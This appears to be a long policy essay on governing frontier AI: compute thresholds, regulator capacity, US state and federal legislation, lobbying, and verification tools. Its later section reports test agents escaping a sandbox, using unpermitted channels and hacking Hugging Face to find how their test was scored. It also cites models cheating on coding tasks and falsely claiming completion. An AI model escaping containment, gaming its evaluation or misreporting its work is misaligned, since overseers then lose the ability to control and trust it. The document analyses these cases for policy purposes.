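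Before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI knew its agents had some hacking ability, because it was testing for it, but it did not expect them to leave the test and attack a real company together. The attack ended on 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. A regulator that relied on what OpenAI knew would have learned the source of the attack at least a week after it ended.

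Anderljung and colleagues call their second difficulty the deployment safety problem. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a widely used model, because attackers keep finding ways around safeguards and the harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. One example is the "nudification" tools of 2026, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Omnibus bans systems built for this purpose from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers general image tools if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse reported to them. The law thus makes safety a continuing duty without requiring a perfect filter, which nobody knows how to build.

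The third problem is proliferation. Training a leading model is very expensive, but running a finished one is cheap, so far more people can misuse a model than could have built it. Anderljung and colleagues list some early cases. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better language model. An open copy of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about two years. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the parameters online.

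In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that others commonly matched or improved on new results within one to two years. By early 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If an authority needs a year to respond to a dangerous new ability, models that anyone can download may already have it by then. In that case, restricting the original developer would no longer contain the ability.

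### Drawing the line in computing power

Regulators who can't predict a model's abilities can instead regulate something they can count, most often the number of calculations used to train it. Martinet and colleagues give three reasons for this choice: computing power is measurable, it strongly influences what a model can do, and governments can control it because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs.

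In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as a first threshold for frontier models, probably more than anyone had used until then. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a training run of that size needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is hard to hide. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks.

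A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and better methods halve the computing needed for the same result every year. After two years, a developer can reach that ability with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations without falling under the rule. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so companies far from the frontier start to train models above the threshold, and the rule burdens some ordinary models.

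Changing the threshold can't correct both errors, because a higher one exempts the ordinary models but misses more of the efficient, dangerous ones, and a lower one does the reverse. Developers can also improve a model cheaply after the main training. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 training a version of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using answers from an OpenAI model.

Anderljung and colleagues knew their marker was rough and wanted regulators to refine it, since good data and new algorithms can make up for a lack of computing power. The marker works better for choosing which models to examine first than for defining which ones are dangerous. But examiners then have to find the dangerous abilities, including those nobody expected.

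### Waiting for evidence

All this leaves legislators short of evidence when a rule would help most. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by an international panel of scientists, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Delaying a rule to do more research makes sense if the research prevents more harm than the delay allows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule written today has a 50 percent chance of being badly designed, and that a bad rule does 20 units of harm to society. The expected harm from acting now is then 10. If a year of research cuts the chance of a bad rule to 10 percent, the expected harm falls to 2, but society also suffers whatever harm the rule would have prevented in that year. Waiting is better if this additional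 harm is below 8. That is quite plausible for a faulty chatbot but may not be for a possible catastrophe, because even a 0.1 percent chance of 10,000 units of harm adds 10.

The calculation assumes that waiting produces evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that it will without help from regulators. They were responding to calls for "evidence-based" policy, such as *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, a piece by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that evidence is indispensable, but that a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco companies asked for more proof to delay regulation in the 1960s, and fossil fuel companies did the same in the 1980s.

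The companies that might face regulation hold much of the evidence about AI. If they keep their test results private, the chance of a bad rule may still be 50 percent after a year of waiting, in which case the delay harms society and brings no benefit. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell therefore want the first rules to make developers and governments produce and share information about risks. Such rules are easier to justify under uncertainty because they do less harm than a ban if the danger turns out to be small.

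The historical comparison is weaker than this proposal. Tobacco companies hid evidence of a harm that had already killed many people, while some of the worst predicted harms from AI have never happened. A demand for evidence can also be sincere, but it does not always justify delay. Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems of managing frontier risks into those where scientists disagree, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where the right practice is known but companies do not follow it. The need for more research is a reason to wait only in the first case.

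### The case for delay and for existing law

Some people defend late rules. Thierer has long argued that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission first, and on that view the pacing problem also protects inventors from hasty prohibitions. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* argues more cautiously that a new technology may come to nothing, wasting the regulators' work, and that a rule written before anyone understands the technology may cover too much or too little.

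The AI Act supports the case for waiting to some extent. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared only six days before national governments agreed their position. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the law would have largely ignored some of the most important AI products of the decade. Legislators have also had to revise parts of the Act after passing it. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a "safety component" because the old one risked treating harmless systems as high-risk. It also softens a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, after complaints that the duty did not suit every company.

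But an early law with gaps might still have been better than none if the EU could amend it easily. The argument for delay is good when mistakes in the law are hard to undo and mistakes in the technology are easy to undo. The harm is easy to undo when a spam filter loses emails, but not when a published model helps people make weapons.

A second reply is that the gap is much smaller than it looks, because general law already applies. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the message. A bank that discriminates against borrowers cannot excuse itself by blaming an algorithm, and an injured person can sue a negligent manufacturer. Anderljung and colleagues themselves think existing laws should already cover people who deliberately build a narrow model for a dangerous purpose. The Omnibus legislators also note that conduct covered by their new ban may violate criminal law. These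 laws do not need updating for every new model, because they prohibit a result or a kind of conduct, whatever technology is used.

General law applies from the first day, but it can take years to have an effect because someone has to bring a case. It took more than four years to stop Robodebt. Negligence also depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. Ziosi and colleagues find no settled professional practice for much of frontier AI, so a judge would have little to compare the defendant's conduct with.

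Existing law also permits some practices that were fairly harmless until AI made them easy, such as mining the location data that American agencies buy without a warrant. Stricter enforcement will not close these gaps.

### Rules that can change

If legislators must act before they know enough, they can at least make their mistakes less harmful. Suppose that in the earlier calculation a review after one year lets them repair a bad rule, reducing the loss from 20 to 4. Acting now then has an expected loss of 2. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.4 plus the harm done in the meantime, so it is better only if that harm is below 1.6, compared with 8 without the review.

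The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its list of banned practices under review, and the nudification ban shows that the list can grow quickly. Sexualised image editing became a scandal in early 2026, negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May, and it takes effect in December. The negotiators were lucky that a bill to amend the Act was already under way. The Act's general evaluation is not due until August 2029 and then recurs every four years, which is enough time for twelve doublings at the current pace.

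Review makes the law less stable, and it can weaken rules as well as strengthen them. The Omnibus, for example, banned nudification tools but also postponed the high-risk duties. When a deadline moves, a company that has already paid to comply loses part of its advantage, and next time it may wait to see whether the deadline moves again. The Omnibus therefore sets fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. This gives companies some certainty, but they may have to comply without the standards if these are late again.

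Legislators can also delegate the details. The Commission may update certain parts of the AI Act on its own, including the computing-power threshold. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* explains that this power runs for five years from August 2024 and continues unless Parliament or the national governments object. Legislators also delegate through technical standards. Both methods can be quicker than passing a new law, but they move decisions away from elected politicians, and the missing standards show that delegation does not guarantee speed.

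A third method is to write the law in general terms. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, with specific rules, such as a duty to run a particular test. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they soon become outdated, and companies may comply with them without making anything safer. The paper recommends starting with principles under close supervision and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. The nudification ban works partly in this way, because it measures a provider's safeguards against the state of the art. As filters improve, the duty becomes stricter without a new vote. However, a provider cannot be sure in advance whether its safeguards are good enough, and that uncertainty may be harder on small companies than on large ones.

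Incident reporting could supply some of the missing evidence. If developers must report serious failures promptly, regulators can notice a pattern and warn other companies before the same thing happens to them. Aviation has improved this way for decades. But reporting cannot prevent the first accident, so it suits frequent, limited failures much better than a single catastrophe. It also relies on companies to recognise an incident and admit it. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would not have produced an early warning about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI learned of the attack before it learned that its own agents were responsible.

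## Why regulators lack the means: staff, information, jurisdiction and lobbying

If AI stopped improving, legislators would have time to catch up, but the agencies that enforce their laws would still be small and depend on companies for information. Americans would still disagree about which government should regulate AI, and the companies would still help write the rules.

### Staff and money

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At Anthropic's current revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

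The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Dagens PS, cites a slightly lower estimate of about 35 people supervising the most powerful models and says the work will probably take more than 150. If the safety unit divided 40 people among the five leading developers, each would get eight, and nobody would be left for the rest of the market.

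Pay makes it hard to hire more staff. The office has advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Those salaries are decent for an academic, but AI companies pay far more. In 2025 the office was still looking for a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. In a recruitment call that closed in September, the EU AI Office (2026) offered one-year contracts that could be extended to a total of six years.

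Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but no regulatory powers. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October the government promised it another £120 million.

The US counterpart has neither the money nor the powers, although it is closest to most of the leading developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At its planned rate for 2026, OpenAI would spend $10 million on computing power in less than two hours. CAISI also has a $10 million loan over two years, and the British institute has more than three times its staff, according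 to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, but he thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. At a hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it could use more resources. He said the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

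More money would not make CAISI independent. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, although its page at NIST, its parent standards agency, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released that month.

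Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the center more money and attention, while others fear it will suppress findings the industry dislikes. CAISI must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a duty that fits poorly with its job of looking for dangers in that technology.

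The British institute shows what a better-funded and more secure agency can do. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model too, so the difference may partly reflect what the administration let CAISI share.

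### Who holds the evidence

Even a large agency would need facts that only developers have, such as what they are training and how their models behaved in tests. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes how California's SB 53 tries to obtain this information. The state lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check.

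So far, regulators rely more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they report. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The bill gave them 15 days to report an incident and let them share internal assessments confidentially, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar publishing and reporting requirements from January 2027.

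These laws make a company's promises public, so outsiders can notice when it breaks them. They cannot reveal incidents that the company missed or decided were not critical. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, complains that companies' own risk reports underestimate threats and omit important incidents. Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps, but only if they know about the problem and are willing to risk their careers.

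Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains. An auditor can find out that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But a compliance audit checks whether a company met its obligations, so a company that has written itself an undemanding framework may still pass.

Because the company hires the auditor, it can shop around for a favorable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is dangerous and each auditor has a 70 percent chance of noticing. If a regulator assigns one auditor at random, the danger goes unnoticed 30 percent of the time. If the company can sound out four auditors and hire one who sees no problem, the danger goes unnoticed 76 percent of the time, assuming the auditors judge independently. Letting the regulator choose the auditor would solve this problem. Banning fees that depend on the result would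 not, because an auditor would still want next year's contract.

California's SB 813 creates a system of government-approved auditors that AI developers can choose to use. If someone later sues the developer, the audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case. California must publish the criteria for approving auditors by May 2027.

Embedded evaluators can see more than an annual auditor because they are present when the company makes decisions. They can follow a model through training and internal use, and hear about near misses that never reach a formal report. But companies currently grant this access voluntarily and can end it when the findings become inconvenient. Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators all the access the companies promised. A law could give evaluators a right to stay and to report to a regulator, but it could do less about the risk that evaluators who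 work beside a company's staff for years come to share the staff's assumptions.

The EU can compel AI companies to provide information. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Some concerned safety and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can fine a company for misleading answers and can then evaluate the model itself.

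Regulators' power under the AI Act has a large gap, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so it was unclear whether the Act applied, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Developers may keep their most capable systems in-house for months, and regulators know least about these systems.

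### Washington and the states

The US Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. In 2025 the House voted to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, without federal rules to replace it. Dario Amodei objected that this would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*.

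The ban did not become law, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging state regulation, and a Justice Department task force is targeting state laws, including California's. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

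There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and about 11 percent became law, according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. The article argues that states competing for investment may gut their rules to attract companies, or use the rules to extract favours from companies that cannot easily move their data centres.

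State laws on frontier safety, though, seem to conflict little so far. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Overriding them without a strong replacement would remove most of the country's binding rules on frontier safety.

The federal government has intervened anyway, using powers meant for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic halted access to Mythos and Fable after the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

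The episode shows that the US government can stop a model quickly, but how it made the decision is less reassuring. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than laws or ordinary agency rules.

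In September Trump turned to a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed. It calls for companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord leaves room for later regulation but is not binding, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

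The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026. The details of California's proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act come from *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Measure | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
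| SB 315, Illinois | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent compliance audits |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations to the state | Independent monitors inside companies, emergency shutdown orders, power to cap recursive self-improvement |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Revised on 19 November, not passed | Power to halt dangerous models, a national minimum standard |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary internal and external audits |

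States have acted faster than Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53, a less strict bill, a year later. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to speed up the audit laws and prepare recommendations on shutdown powers and embedded auditors. According to Business Today's *Panic button*, he blamed Washington's "abject failure" to provide oversight. The recommendations appeared two months later, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on them with the legislature from January. Hashim and his colleagues therefore think the states offer the best chance of quick action.

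Turning the recommendations into law may take longer. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January. A bill can take effect sooner if it passes with a two-thirds vote or goes through the budget, and the governor may be able to act faster by executive order or under emergency powers. He also cites an estimate that only about 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in the state, so the staff shortage extends to the people who would help draft the laws.

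Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter AI rules, counts 56 Democrats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House that will convene in January 2027. A bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, so a bill may need enough votes to override a veto.

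Wiblin sees ways to make progress without them. Congress could add money for CAISI to a spending bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign. It could also make company staff testify under oath about incidents they have not fully explained, which would provide some of the missing evidence without a new law. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI in early December found no clear agreement on what a federal bill should contain or whether it should override state laws.

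International rules have even less support in Washington. According to Uuk, the US government opposes international regulation, while Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, signed by 20 other countries and supported by the EU. Wiblin suggests that tighter controls on chip exports would strengthen the US position if it ever sought an AI treaty with China.

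### The companies' influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen said companies exert influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned the capture of academics, and 9 mentioned the management of information. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. The counts show which kinds of influence experts have noticed, but not how often a company has changed a law.

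The effect of campaign money is hard to measure, even when the amounts are known. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a journalist quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz takes the withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground. The Democrats' victory fits that view, but voters had other reasons for electing them. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue in the election.

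As part of its lobbying, Anthropic privately showed a few congressional offices a draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington.

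Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators registered with the department to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but developers could pay those evaluators. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

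In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic wanted to override important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. He quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called the bill "astonishingly bad".

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on the power to write new rules and on emergency shutdowns. The best defence of those weaknesses, which he also suggested, is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse both powers. Anthropic has good reason to worry about this, after a year in which the government designated it a supply chain risk and forced two of its models offline.

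Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft only put the company's published proposals into legislative language, as policymakers had requested. He promised to revise the part that overrides state law and agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also pointed out that a court could halt a developer's internal use of a model, and that developers would have to report when a model escaped and reached outside systems.

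Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use but objected to requiring a court order first. Because some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, he wants the government to stop a dangerous model at once and let the company challenge the decision afterwards.

Cimino defended the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion by saying they came from California law. In that law, the figures define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they would also limit when the government could step in, so a high figure matters much more. The Hugging Face attack caused far less harm than that. Under the draft, the government could have blocked the model only by showing that something much worse was imminent.

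Drafting legislation and staffing regulators both require people who understand the technology, which is the usual defence of industry involvement. A company that has worked with outside evaluators knows about problems that a congressional office might miss, such as developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on models at OpenAI. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A regulator that refused to hire anyone with ties to the industry would have very few candidates.

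But companies can share their expertise in public, where other experts can challenge it. Anthropic's draft got that kind of scrutiny only because it leaked. Independent critics may also be scarce. Dan Hendrycks, a signatory of an open statement against Anthropic, says that many AI safety groups privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. He did not name them, so nobody can check the claim, but some of Wei's experts saw the same kind of dependence among academics.

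### Regulatory debt and a FINRA for AI

Ramzanali and Lenhart think the American problem is much older than AI. They borrow the term "technical debt" from software, where programmers who take shortcuts to meet a deadline make later changes harder. Similarly, "regulatory debt" builds up when a government applies laws written for other purposes to new technologies instead of passing suitable ones.

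Privacy is the main example. In 1973 a government committee proposed general principles for handling personal data, including a ban on secret databases. Congress put them into the Privacy Act of 1974, which covered only federal agencies. Congress then regulated businesses one scandal or sector at a time. In 1988, for example, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. A 1978 law limited the government's access to bank records but not how banks could use customers' data.

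The consequences go well beyond privacy, because AI companies train on data from the web and from data brokers, rent computers from the large cloud companies, and reach users through search engines and app stores. A law for a few frontier developers would leave these markets as they are. American agencies, for instance, could still buy location records from brokers without a warrant.

Ramzanali and Lenhart therefore want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. This would give decisions like the June suspension a firmer legal basis. But the agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as CAISI, and a president could try to control it too. A broad mandate could also delay urgent rules while Congress argues about privacy and competition. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws for a few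 frontier companies may be necessary now, so Congress could pass those first and have the new agency enforce them later.

An industry body might be quicker to set up. In summer 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American securities brokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Such a body could charge its members fees, pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and change technical standards without waiting for Congress.

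Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because of the public institutions above it. FINRA enforces federal law as well as industry standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves and supervises its work. The advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision. An AI version of FINRA would have no comparable body of federal law to enforce, and the closest thing to a supervising agency is CAISI, which developers have no legal duty to obey.

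## The case for putting technical work first

The simplest reason for putting technical research ahead of governance is that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what they are told. If a well-staffed regulator ordered developers to release only such systems, no developer could be sure of complying. People who favour putting technical work first also argue that aligned AI could later help repair weak institutions, and that governments need technical tools to enforce almost any rule about AI.

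### Agents that left their tests

The attack on Hugging Face shows how far some of the most capable systems are from being technically safe. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, running with reduced safeguards, on computers it had tried to cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet, communicated through channels they had no permission to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

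Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test they were taking. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing the task OpenAI had set them, but by means it had neither requested nor allowed.

OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Other evidence also points to alignment problems, including the unreliability that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished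 in 29 percent of samples. These are not everyday error rates, because ordinary work is easier.

The incident is weaker evidence that governance has to wait. The behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Better alignment methods might have prevented the behaviour, but a rule requiring companies to stop testing after the first escape might have prevented the attack even if nobody understood why the agents were escaping. OpenAI also asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their report could not settle how the company had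 handled the earlier warnings.

Laws cannot govern an AI system that is already out of human control, since a fine does not stop it. Before then, they can still bind the people who build it. If those people don't know how to make it safe, the law can forbid them to build it, but governments would have to enforce that ban for as long as anyone knew how to build the system, and enforcement would get harder as training got cheaper. So unless a ban can last indefinitely, somebody has to solve the technical problem eventually. Similarly, engineers had to invent high-containment laboratories before anyone could require biologists to use them, and the invention does not protect anyone from a laboratory that ignores the requirement.

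### Leaving the institutions to aligned AI

Some people accept that today's institutions are weak but still want to solve alignment first. If AI far more capable than people is misaligned, they argue, it will take over and our institutions won't matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to draft better laws, broker treaties and expose corruption. Either way, they conclude, work on institutions can wait. A little evidence supports the claim that aligned AI could help. In an experiment cited in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

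Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that paper, still reject the plan. They expect AI to pack a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people and institutions work at about the same speed as now. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. They agree that some work can wait, since there is little point in people searching for drugs that AI will soon find. But other problems will arise before AI can help solve them. For example, a leader could seize a country with only moderately capable AI, because he would already have soldiers, money and supporters. A wiser system built later could not restore the balance of power if he controlled it.

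Some chances to act also disappear early. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives keep their posts for years, so those in charge when very powerful AI arrives may take office well before then. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

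Their best example is an agreement to share power. Suppose two rival countries each value the first fifth of the world's resources at 16 and each further fifth at half as much as the one before, so that everything is worth 31. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning the race to superintelligence can expect 6.2, and would much prefer a guaranteed fifth, worth 16. Its rival, with an 80 percent chance, can expect 24.8 and would prefer a guaranteed four-fifths, worth 30. Both should sign before the race is decided, because afterwards the winner would have 31 and would only lose by sharing.

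The winner would also gain by breaking an earlier promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such commitments are very hard to make credible, and suggest that AI might help. This partly supports the case for putting technical work first, because a deal that neither side can check may be worth little.

The plan to wait also overlooks that somebody has to direct the help. Superintelligent advice might be available to everyone or only to the heads of a few companies. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, officials already choose advisers partly for their loyalty. Officials can also ignore good advice, as those who ran Robodebt did. An adviser aligned with a president will help him strengthen the courts if he wants to, but it will also help him weaken them unless its developer has trained it to refuse.

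Developers need to decide in advance what their systems should do when instructions conflict. Suppose an AI is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. The developers must choose how sure the AI has to be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Training the AI to apply that threshold is a technical problem, but solving alignment would not make the political choice of a threshold any easier.

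The case against waiting is weaker if AI develops slowly, because people could postpone more decisions until they had better advice. But ordinary institutions would also have more time to manage without that advice.

### Tools for inspectors

Enforcing a limit on AI development requires inspectors with methods for checking compliance. Technical AI governance develops these methods, along with the measurements and analysis that rules depend on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) surveys the field's unsolved problems.

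Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a company declares a smaller one. It gives inspectors a training log with copies of the model saved at 1,000 points. The inspectors choose 60 stretches between saved copies at random, repeat the training for each, and check that the result matches the next saved copy. If the company faked 5 percent of the log, the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching it, and the check takes about 6 percent of the computing power of the original run. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the inspectors must tolerate small discrepancies, and a company could try to hide false entries within that tolerance.

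This checks only the run that the company declared, and the company might have done another in secret. A run at the limit would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days, which is 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, so the secret run would use 8 percent of them. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips at the end of 2025, so the run would use less than half a percent of its capacity for a year. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5 percent of the chips' time and distinguish training from answering customers. A limit a hundred times higher would be much easier to police, because a run of that size would take nearly half of OpenAI's capacity for a year.

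The other example is an audit of a finished model. An auditor can learn a lot by asking the model questions, but rare behaviour is hard to find this way. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have a 1 percent chance of revealing it, and it takes about three million to reach a 95 percent chance. Examining the model's internals might be quicker, but the auditor would need access to the weights (the trained parameters), and anyone who steals a copy of them can run the model.

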